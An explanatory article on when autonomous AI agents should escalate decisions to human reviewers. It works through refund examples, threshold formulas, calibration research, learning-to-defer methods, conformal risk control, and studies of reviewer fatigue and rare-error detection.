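# When should an autonomous system stop for human review, and does the review help?

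## What is a review threshold, and what would it mean for oversight to improve a system?

A review threshold is a line beyond which an automated system must pass a case to a person instead of acting on it. The line may be a score, a sum of money or a type of action. Automated systems now pay refunds, rank job applicants, read medical scans and write software, often handling most cases alone while people review the rest. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Whether human review improves the results depends heavily on what one measures and what one compares it with.

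Refunds are a simple example because the review threshold is an amount of money. *Set up two-party approvals*, a manual page from the payment company Stripe, explains how a business can require a second person's approval for any refund above a chosen amount. Suppose a shop chooses $200 and has its complaints handled by an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can carry out actions in other software. The agent refunds $40 for a broken lamp without review. When it attempts a $350 refund, Stripe's software holds the payment and opens a request for a reviewer, a staff member chosen by the shop. Handing a case to a person in this way is called escalating it. If the reviewer approves, the refund goes out automatically. If the reviewer refuses, the refund isn't paid, and the refusal is called an override because a human decision has replaced the system's. A request that nobody approves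 within 14 days expires.

### Oversight before, during and after the action

The $200 rule requires approval in advance, so the action waits until a person agrees to it. The shop could instead let every refund go out at once and have a supervisor watch them, with a button that pauses the agent. Customers would not have to wait, but the supervisor would have to notice a bad refund among the good ones and pause the agent in time. Or the shop could rely on audits, with someone reading a sample of last week's refunds every Monday. An audit rarely gets the money back, but it can show that the agent misapplies the returns policy, and the shop can then correct that mistake for all later cases.

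In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, says that oversight of the running system may be the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before a decision takes effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers watch results in aggregate and retrain or redesign the system. Slower kinds of oversight, such as systemic oversight, arguably deserve more weight than the EDPS gives them, because some faults show only in aggregate. If the agent turns down customers with foreign names slightly more often than others, no single refusal will reveal the pattern.

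*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, orders such arrangements by how much the user still does. At the lowest level of autonomy, the user is an operator. For example, a clerk decides each refund and has the agent fetch order histories when needed. As a collaborator, the clerk shares the queue with the agent and can take over any case. As a consultant, the clerk comments and requests changes but may be unable to take over, and the agent plans and does the work. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or when an action is consequential enough to need a signature. An observer has only the activity log and an emergency off-switch.

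The essay mainly argues that developers choose the level and that a very capable agent can still run at a low one. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) drew on the scheme for its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which has four levels and gives a payment above a predefined amount as a typical case for an approver. A threshold puts more than one level in the same system. The shop's clerk is an observer for the $40 refund and an approver for the $350 one. The user in the Knight scheme can also be another AI system, and approval by a separate program or model instead of a person is usually called an automated check.

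### What the line can rest on

A dollar threshold is easy to check because the amount is on the invoice. It is also easy to evade, since two refunds of $175 would avoid a review that one refund of $350 would trigger. Stripe's rules can also count requests over a period, which would catch some of these split refunds, and they can apply to agents without applying to human staff. A threshold can also be a fixed list of actions, with no number. Stripe's default rules for agents cover every refund, payout, outbound payment, outbound transfer, currency conversion and subscription cancellation, so the shop with the $200 threshold has loosened the default.

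Other triggers call for more judgment. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, for irreversible ones such as deleting data or sending a message, and for atypical behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* advises developers to grade each tool that an agent can use as low, medium or high risk. The grade depends on whether the tool only reads data or also changes it, whether the change is reversible, what permissions the tool needs and how much money is at stake. OpenAI also recommends that an agent hand a customer over to a person after repeated failure, such as several unsuccessful attempts to establish what the customer wants.

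Many systems also estimate the probability that a proposed action is right, called a confidence score, and escalate when the score falls below a threshold. This rule ignores how much harm a mistake would do, so it can escalate the wrong actions. For example, an agent might score a $5,000 refund at 99% and a $30 refund at 80%. If the scores are accurate, the expected loss is $50 on the large refund (1% of $5,000) and $6 on the small one (20% of $30). With a 90% threshold, the system would send the $30 refund to a reviewer and pay the $5,000 refund without review.

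One remedy is to keep the triggers separate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an agent escalate if its probability of success is below a set level, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. The agent therefore escalates any action on the list, however confident it is. The alternative is to vary the confidence threshold with the stakes. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) does this by deriving the threshold from the cost of a reviewer's time relative to the cost of an error.

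Somebody has to build the handover to human review. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will automatically pass unusual cases to people, because a system may register high uncertainty and still continue if it has no mechanism for doing anything else.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 refunds in one week, and 20 of them are wrong because the customer is not owed the money. The base rate of errors is 2%. Suppose also that 100 of the refunds, including 8 of the 20 wrong ones, exceed $200. The agent settles the other 900 alone, so its coverage is 90%.

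A miss is a wrong action that gets through, and the threshold alone causes 12 of them, the wrong refunds below $200. A false alarm is a correct action that the system stops or escalates. There are 92 here, which is normal when errors are rare. Even above the threshold, where errors are four times as common as in the whole week's work, a reviewer looks at about eleven good refunds for every bad one. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the small errors, but it would also reduce coverage and cause many more false alarms.

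The reviewer also makes both kinds of error. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until they seem strong enough to justify stepping in. Suppose the reviewer stops 6 of the 8 wrong refunds and approves 2, and also refuses 10 of the 92 good ones. The reviewer approves the other 82 good refunds, so those false alarms only take time and delay the refunds. If the same person would have approved only 1 of the 8 wrong refunds without seeing a recommendation, the extra miss is an instance of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

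Confidence scores should be tested separately for calibration. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. For example, of 100 refunds that the agent scores at 90%, about 90 should be right. If only 70 are right, a shop that approves all of them without review gets three times the errors it planned for.

Gaps like this, and much larger ones, are common. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents using three leading models of the time, asking them to estimate how likely finished programming work was to be correct on 100 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77%, but 22% of the work was correct. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that stated confidence was consistently higher than the success rate. It concludes that the scores are useful for ranking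 cases, but not as probabilities unless recalibrated.

Training can bring an agent's stated confidence closer to its observed success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small open model for confidence that matched the eventual outcome of simulated household tasks. The model's expected calibration error, the average distance between stated confidence and observed success, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

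Even well-calibrated scores may not show which cases to escalate. An agent that scored every refund in the example at 98% would be perfectly calibrated, since 980 of the 1,000 are right, but its scores would give no help in choosing which ones to escalate. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied also had this weakness. Their standard reviews scored a correct piece of work above an incorrect one between 51% and 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Recalibration can correct the general level of such scores, but it can't improve how they rank the cases.

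### Better than what, and at what?

A claim that oversight improves performance needs a comparison. Comparing people and the system together with people alone shows whether staff do better with the agent than without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, call this gain augmentation. Comparing the combination with the system alone shows whether the reviewer adds anything. The most demanding comparison is with whichever of the two does better by itself, and a gain over that is synergy. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the combinations achieved augmentation on average but not synergy.

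The right comparison depends on the decision. A shop deciding whether to give its clerks an agent should compare clerks using the agent with clerks working alone. If it already runs the agent and is deciding whether to hire a reviewer, it should compare the agent plus reviewer with the agent alone. Evidence of augmentation, meaning that people do better with an agent than without one, is of little use for that decision.

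Definitions of good oversight differ, sometimes only implicitly, on whether it must improve on the system working alone. The EDPS considers oversight meaningful when it improves the quality of the system's decisions, which implies that comparison. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective: taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and synergy. A reviewer who is good at detecting bad refunds can still make the overall results worse by also refusing good ones. The EDPS calls the belief that humans and machines work better together a flawed assumption, and the Knight essay accepts that users may introduce errors an agent would have avoided, for instance when the material is too complex for them to follow.

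Whether review helps also depends on which outcome is measured. Accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, treats all errors alike, so rare severe harm needs its own measure. For example, a slipped decimal point that turns a $350 refund into $35,000 lowers the week's accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, but it may cost the shop more than all its other mistakes in a month.

Human review can restore quality but slow the work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that human intervention could make up for the agent's technical limits but took extra time; one class of escalated chats ran 40.8% longer than comparable chats that people handled from start to finish. Review can also be expensive. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the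 database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking agent. Review can make a system more or less fair, since a reviewer may correct its bias or introduce a new one.

The table uses the same refund figures and adds some assumptions. Staff working without the agent would get 50 of the same 1,000 requests wrong, and would pay only 1 of the 8 large refunds that customers are not owed. Each request that a person handles takes five minutes.

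| Outcome per 1,000 requests | People alone | System alone | System with review | Better than people alone? | Better than system alone? | Better than both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 20 | 24 | Yes | No | No |
| Wrong refunds above $200 paid out | 1 | 8 | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Hours of staff time | 83 | 0 | 8 | Yes | No | No |

The 24 wrong decisions are the 12 small refunds that nobody reviewed, the 2 large ones that the reviewer approved, and the 10 good ones that the reviewer refused. Review therefore makes the agent slightly less accurate but much better at avoiding large losses. A shop could reasonably want the reviewer just to avoid those losses, particularly if customers who are wrongly refused can complain and get their money. The accuracy result is also sensitive to the number of good refunds refused. If the reviewer refused 4 instead of 10, the total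 would drop to 18 wrong decisions and the arrangement would show synergy.

Filling in the table requires the right answer for all 1,000 requests, which a real shop does not know. Some of the customers it refuses will give up, and nobody will find out whether the shop owed them the money. This is the problem of selective outcomes, where the true result is visible only for some cases, and which ones depends on what the system or the reviewer decided.

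## Where should the threshold lie?

The best review threshold depends on how likely the system is to be right, how likely the reviewer is to be right about the same case, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much effort a review takes. Calculating the threshold from those four numbers takes two lines of algebra. Estimating the numbers is harder, and the reviewer's accuracy is probably the easiest to overlook.

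### With a perfect reviewer

Suppose the shop's agent has probability p of being right about a refund. A wrong decision costs the shop c_w, and a review costs c_l in staff time. Suppose for now that the reviewer never makes a mistake. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. If it escalates, the cost is c_l. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

c_l < (1 − p) × c_w,

which is the same as

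p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

If a wrong decision costs $200 and a review costs $10, the threshold is 1 − 10/200, or 0.95. When the agent is 95% confident, acting alone has an expected cost of $10, the same as a review. At 90% confidence, the expected cost is $20, so escalating saves $10. At 99%, it is $2, so a review would waste $8. *Act or Escalate?* proves that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided that the agent's probabilities are accurate.

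The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character-reading machines that could decline to name a character, an ability researchers now call a reject option. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. In the general form of Chow's rule, the machine rejects a case when its chance of error exceeds a threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives this threshold as a ratio. The top is how much worse it is to reject a case than to get it right, and the bottom is how much worse it is to get the case wrong than to get it right. If being correct carries no penalty, the threshold is c_l/c_w, as in the rule above.

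Chow returned to the subject in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which relates the error rate to the share of cases that the machine rejects. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that each further rejection removes less error than the one before. If the shop escalates another 100 refund cases on which the agent is about 60% sure, the agent makes about 40 fewer errors. If it escalates another 100 on which the agent is about 95% sure, the agent makes only about five fewer.

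Chow's rule requires accurate probabilities only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if rejecting is a fifth as bad as an error, a system that is more than 80% sure should act, whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

### With a reviewer who makes mistakes

Now suppose the reviewer is right about this particular case with probability q. Escalating costs c_l for the review plus (1 − q) × c_w for the mistakes that the reviewer makes. The agent should escalate when

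c_l + (1 − q) × c_w < (1 − p) × c_w,

which is the same as

p < q − c_l/c_w.

If a mistake still costs $200 and a review $10, the threshold stays at 0.95 for a perfect reviewer. It falls to 0.85 for a reviewer who is right 90% of the time and to 0.65 for one who is right 70% of the time. An agent that is 80% sure should therefore escalate to the 90% reviewer, but act alone if only the 70% reviewer is available, because the shop would pay $10 for a review that made a mistake more likely.

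If the reviewer is weak enough, the agent should send no refunds for review. The agent can only pay or refuse, so if its probabilities are accurate, it always gives the better option a probability of at least 0.50. With a reviewer who is right 55% of the time, the threshold is 0.50, and the agent's confidence never falls below it.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule for any measure of loss. The system should defer when its own expected loss on a case exceeds the expert's by at least the penalty for asking.

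The q in the formula is the reviewer's accuracy on the cases that the system escalates, which are mostly the hard ones, so a figure for all cases can be badly misleading. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied the task of judging whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Individual volunteers correctly classified 96.1% of the pictures used to tune the system, and the model 97.2%. The researchers then had the system defer about 1% of pictures, whose scores fell in an uncertain middle range, and showed 80 of these to 198 people recruited online. Without any message from the model, these people were right 58.4% of the time.

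With the shop's costs, the threshold would be 0.91 if q were 96.1% and 0.53 if q were 58.4%. Part of the gap comes from the experiment's design. The 96.1% figure came from volunteers who did not take part in it, and the researchers picked the 80 pictures so that the model was right on exactly half of them, whereas it was right on 57.7% of all deferred pictures. But people and the model also tended to get the same pictures wrong. Participants who could not see the model's answer were right on 66.3% of the pictures that the model got right, and on only 50.5% of those it got wrong.

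The way the system presents a case also changes q. Telling participants that the model had deferred, without showing its answer, raised their accuracy to 61.9%. Showing the answer without mentioning the deferral did the most harm on pictures the model got wrong, where accuracy fell to 41.9%, worse than guessing. A shop should therefore measure q while reviewers handle escalated cases on the screen they will use at work, and at a realistic pace, since tired reviewers may do worse.

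*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, includes the errors that remain after review in the cost that the threshold should minimise. It proposes that organisations report how often reviewers accept machine errors in a sample and how often they change an output that was already right. Those two rates are more useful than a single q when the two kinds of mistake have different costs.

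### Costly and irreversible errors

The table shows the threshold for a $10 review as the cost of a wrong decision changes.

| Cost of a wrong decision | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer right 90% of the time | Reviewer right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| $200 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| $10,000 | 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.699 |

A fixed rule such as "escalate below 85% confidence" has no general basis. With a perfect reviewer, 85% is the right threshold only if an error costs about 6.7 times as much as a review. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, an error has to cost 20 times as much as a review. If the reviewer is right 85% of the time or less, no error is expensive enough to justify an 85% threshold.

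As the bottom row of the table shows, the threshold never rises above the reviewer's own accuracy, however serious the error. This seems to conflict with the common advice to send every irreversible action to a person. The result follows from the formula's assumption that wrongly blocking an action is as bad as wrongly allowing it. In the refund example, review raised the number of wrong decisions among the 100 large refunds from 8 to 12, so if all mistakes were equally bad, the shop should not have escalated those refunds.

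For a closer calculation, let d be the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops, f the share of correct actions that the reviewer refuses, and c_b the cost of each such refusal. Review pays for itself when

(1 − p) × d × c_w > p × f × c_b + c_l.

The reviewer in the refund example stopped 75% of the wrong refunds and refused about 11% of the good ones. Suppose the same reviewer approves deletions of customer records, where a wrong deletion costs $10,000 and a wrong refusal causes a delay that costs $20. The threshold is then about 0.998, so almost every deletion should go to review. If a wrong refusal also cost $10,000, the threshold would be about 0.87. The case for reviewing irreversible actions is therefore strongest when a delay does little harm. It is weaker for actions such as urgent medical treatment, where refusing can do as much harm as going ahead.

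This assumes that the shop can buy as much review as it wants, but the number of reviewers is often fixed. The threshold then has to keep the queue small enough for them to handle. Bondi and colleagues chose the deferral range that gave the highest accuracy without sending more than a set share of pictures to people. At a 1% deferral rate, they estimated that about 3 hours of human work a month would replace about 302 hours. When the stakes vary between cases, a shop with limited staff should rank cases by how much a review is expected to save.

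### When the probabilities are wrong

An agent that overstates its chance of being right in effect lowers the threshold the shop set. If its scores are 10 points too high, a 0.95 threshold works like one at 0.85. A refund with a true probability of 86% then scores 96% and goes out without review. Sending it has an expected cost of $28, while a review would have cost $10. Scores that are too low waste reviewers' time. *Act or Escalate?* proves that the expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias in either direction.

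Kaddour and colleagues found that programming agents were overconfident by far more than 10 points. For failed tasks, 62% of the agents' estimates put the chance of success at 70% or more. When agents using Gemini 3 Pro gave scores near 100%, only about 20% of the work was correct, so neither an 85% nor a 95% threshold would have stopped much. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found overconfidence, and the reasoning models it tested, which work through a problem at length before answering, were no better at predicting their own success.

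For GPT-5.2 Codex, Kaddour and colleagues cut the average gap between stated and actual success to 0.01 by rescaling the agent's confidence scores against known results. But the scores ranked the work poorly and only 35% of it was correct, so most rescaled scores are presumably near 35%. A 95% threshold would then escalate nearly everything, which may well be the right decision for such an agent but would leave almost nothing automated.

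Errors in the probabilities can also differ between types of case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of classifying images from satellite and airborne sensors, showed that Chow's single threshold does not give the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class. A shop could likewise set one threshold for refunds and another for subscription cancellations, if it has enough past cases of each to check the scores.

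*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the available information doesn't settle the answer, from novel ones, which are unlike the training data. Many common classifiers learn how inputs relate to answers but not which inputs are usual. Their confidence scores can reflect ambiguity but not novelty, so a completely new kind of claim may get a high score. The remedy is a separate check on how closely a case resembles past ones, with its own threshold.

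### Training a system to defer

A simple confidence threshold works well enough when the reviewer is about equally accurate on every case, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows for a model that can pass cases to a second model. The threshold can fail when the reviewer is much better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a melanoma detector that is bad at recognising the non-pigmented kind. A confidence threshold would send those cases to a doctor, but the model should keep them if the doctor is even worse at them.

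Madras and colleagues call their solution learning to defer. They train the model on the errors of the whole system, counting the model's loss when it decides and the human's loss when it defers. They prove that the older reject option is the special case in which the human's expected loss is the same for every example. In experiments with simulated decision-makers who were accurate, biased or inconsistent, deferring models could make the combined system more accurate and fairer. For example, a model can learn to defer less often on cases from a group that the human treats unfairly.

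Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the method a firmer mathematical basis. If all errors are equally serious and asking the expert has no drawback, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Their training method treats "defer" as one more possible answer and needs only a sample of the expert's past decisions. They also showed why training the model first and choosing a threshold afterwards can be a mistake. Suppose cases fall into two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger one, and the model is too simple to handle both. The model may do badly on both groups if it is trained on all the cases without the deferral rule, but if the two are trained together, it can specialize in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

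Retraining a large modern model for each new team of reviewers would be very expensive, so some recent work leaves the model unchanged and learns only when to defer. Soen and colleagues consider two reweighted versions of the data, one that gives more weight to cases the model handles well and another that does the same for the expert. The system defers a case if it is sufficiently more typical of the expert's version than of the model's. Their method was competitive with existing ones, held up better when they corrupted the data, and let them change the share of deferred cases without full retraining.

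These methods are attractive, but I don't expect them to work well when a system's designers know little about its reviewers, because the methods learn from records of experts' decisions. Those records often come from people who were working alone. Bondi and colleagues point out that most research of this kind assumes people behave the same way once they are part of a system that refers its difficult cases to them. Their results suggest that people behave differently.

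An agent that takes many steps must also decide when to ask for help. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses an agent that updates its estimate of success as it works and can hand over to a stronger model at any point. Under the paper's assumptions, the best threshold changes over the course of the task. This makes sense because the agent can wait for more evidence early on but has little left to learn near the end. It is doubtful that current agents can use such a rule. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chance of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. The agents' confidence usually fell as they worked, but it fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones.

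### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

The formulas so far require a number for how harmful each error is. Some organisations would rather set an acceptable error rate. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to choose a threshold from past cases so that the expected loss on the next case stays below a chosen limit. The method works with any model and does not need calibrated scores.

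Here is how the shop could use it. It collects n past refunds for which it knows the right decision, and counts a loss of 1 whenever the agent would have acted without review and been wrong. Raising the threshold can only reduce that count. The shop then picks the lowest threshold at which

(automated errors + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit. With 999 past refunds and a limit of 1%, the threshold has to be high enough that at most 9 of them were both automated and wrong. The added 1 is a safety margin for the unknown next case, and it matters most when data are scarce. With fewer than 99 past refunds, no threshold can meet a 1% limit and the agent has to escalate everything.

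*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee applies to the expected loss, averaged over both the past cases and the new one. It therefore does not cover a particular refund, or the one threshold that the shop happens to get. In a test on images of polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels that the model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so individual runs often exceeded 10%.

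It also matters which error rate the shop limits. *CRC-Router* (2026), a method for medical imaging, controls the probability that a finding is both wrong and accepted by the system. If the shop limits this kind of rate to 1% of all refunds and automates a tenth of them, up to one in ten automated refunds could be wrong. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) therefore treats the total risk from automated cases and the risk per automated case as separate targets.

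The method assumes that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) warns that this may not hold in practice. A shop's refunds change after Christmas, or once customers learn which excuses the agent accepts. *CORA* (2026), which applies the method to harmful actions by an agent operating a phone, cites work on the further problem of successive events depending on each other. The shop also needs the right answer for each past case, but selective outcomes may hide many of these answers. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) adds that the basic method uses a fixed set of past cases and does not account for reviewers' workload. A live threshold therefore needs regular audits.

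A deeper limitation is that the proof requires the loss never to rise as the threshold becomes more cautious. Errors in automated cases meet this condition, but the errors of the whole system may not, because a reviewer can get wrong what the agent would have got right. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the actual loss can exceed the limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition with one about how stable the chosen threshold is, which may eventually help. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) states that its guarantees do not cover cases sent for human review.

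### Where language models put the threshold

For many agents, nobody has chosen a threshold, and the language model decides whether to go ahead or ask. *Act or Escalate?*, by Matthew DosSantos DiSorbo and Harang Ju, measured the implicit thresholds of eight models from four families. The main tasks used records of human decisions and behaviour. The models predicted whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd-workers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher.

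In each test, the model read a case, made a prediction, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most tests, it also read a hint about how accurate a simple rule would be, such as "91% of applications were approved" among applicants with a certain credit score. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hint and fitted a straight line to the escalation rates. They defined the model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

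The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Above 100%, the fitted line implies that the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were certain to be right. Some of the actual curves went up and down, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the differences are too large to be an effect of the fitting. The thresholds followed no obvious pattern. GPT-5-nano had a higher threshold (91%) than the larger GPT-5-mini, but in the Qwen family the smaller model had the lower threshold (56%, compared with 81%). A company that replaces one model with another could therefore change how much work reaches its reviewers without changing any settings.

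The researchers then removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The model was overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's implied estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but across conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. Overconfidence also didn't predict a low threshold. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest implied estimate of its own accuracy and still escalated most of the time.

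Telling models how bad a wrong answer is compared with escalating helped some more than others. The researchers told each model that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, so it should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They then checked how often the model made the right choice given the accuracy in the hint. "Reasoning" in the table means the model was allowed to work through the problem at greater length first.

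| Correct choices between acting and escalating | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the hint, calculated the expected cost of acting and compared it with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice almost every time, including on the film task, which it had not seen in training. But without the hints, its score on the hotel and loan tasks fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as escalating. The model still applied Chow's rule correctly, but it had not learned to estimate p and made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

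The study also assumes a perfect reviewer, because it treats the recorded human answer as correct. If a lender turned down someone who would have repaid, the study scores a model that predicted approval as wrong and treats escalating as the way to get the right answer. This is reasonable for an agent whose job is to do what its user wants, but less so where the user can be mistaken. If the reviewer were right 90% of the time and an error still counted four times as much as an escalation, the best threshold would be 65% instead of 75%, and some escalations that the study scored as correct would have wasted the reviewer's time.

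## What happens to reviewers who see too many cases, or too few errors?

The formulas for the best threshold treat the reviewer's accuracy as fixed. In practice, accuracy can depend on the threshold, which determines how many cases the reviewer sees and how many of them are dangerous.

### A day's queue

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A filter flags 9 of the 10, but it also flags 5% of the 9,990 safe actions, or about 500. The reviewer gets about 509 cases, fewer than 2% of them dangerous. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about eight and a half hours.

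The table adds two other thresholds, with invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Dangerous actions flagged | Safe actions flagged | Cases to review | Share that are dangerous | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less cautious | 7 of 10 | 1% | 107 | 6.5% | 1.8 |
| As above | 9 of 10 | 5% | 509 | 1.8% | 8.5 |
| More cautious | 10 of 10 | 30% | 3,007 | 0.3% | 50 |

Moving from the middle row to the bottom one catches one more dangerous action and adds about 2,500 reviews.

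Delays grow well before the reviewer runs out of time. In a standard model of a queue, where cases arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length, the average time from a case's arrival to the decision is

s/(1 − u),

where s is the average length of a review and u is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. With one-minute reviews, the average is 2 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 10 minutes at 90% and 100 minutes at 99%. If all 509 cases arrive during an eight-hour day, they need 106% of the reviewer's time, so the backlog grows by about 29 cases a day. A second reviewer would cut the average to about 1.4 minutes. Spending 50 seconds on each case instead of 60 would also stop the backlog from growing, and it needs no new staff, so a reviewer under pressure may well do that.

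### Rare dangers are easier to miss

Wolfe and colleagues (2005) first measured how a target's rarity affects people searching for it on a screen. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the reviewer in the example also missed 30%, review with the more cautious threshold would stop about 6 of the 10 dangerous actions, fewer than the 7 that a reviewer who missed nothing would stop with the less cautious threshold.

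The effect has held up well. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons between rare targets (1–30% of displays) and common ones (40–60%), drawn from 29 publications. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but it did not reliably change how well they could tell targets from other objects. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias.

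The shift was about one standard deviation larger in studies that told people after every display whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that a long run of correct "nothing there" answers teaches people not to expect a target. Most workplaces don't give immediate feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the problem there.

People may also stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 displays each. The T appeared on 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between the groups. Mind wandering and a shift towards answering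 "nothing there" could both explain misses, since Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback on accuracy, and Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was weaker without feedback.

The best remedy depends on why reviewers miss errors. A manager could plant known errors in the queue so that reviewers expect to find some, or move people between tasks so that they don't get bored. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planted errors mainly as a test of whether reviewers still catch mistakes, and rotation as a way to prevent fatigue. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in the laboratory, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that raised detection was giving searchers short periods of frequent targets with feedback, and it also raised false alarms.

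### Attention over a long session

Research on long watches began with radar operators in the Second World War. Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of one. They began to miss more jumps after about half an hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of research in *The vigilance decrement*. They note that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging observers to concentrate had no effect.

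Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Klein and Feltmate describe a dispute dating from 1963 over whether observers become worse at recognising a signal or more reluctant to report one, and add that some may just stop looking. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, list depleted attention, falling motivation and mind wandering among the competing explanations, and conclude that no single theory accounts for the evidence.

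Feedback seems to help here, although feedback after every case makes the rare-target effect worse. In an 18-minute experiment, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* found that the ability to recognise signals fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.40 with periodic feedback. Periodic summaries may therefore be better than a verdict on each case. Caruso and colleagues found no sign that such summaries make people more reluctant to report targets, but their data on this came from a single publication.

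In the largest study of people doing their real jobs, specialists' cancer detection rate did not fall as they read mammograms from 200 consecutive women. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed screening mammograms from 1.07 million women in England, read by 360 specialists. The share of women recalled for further tests did fall, from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th woman, and average reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds. In one arm of the trial behind the data, two specialists read each batch in opposite orders. Recalls fell for both, so easier cases at the end of the batch can't explain the fall.

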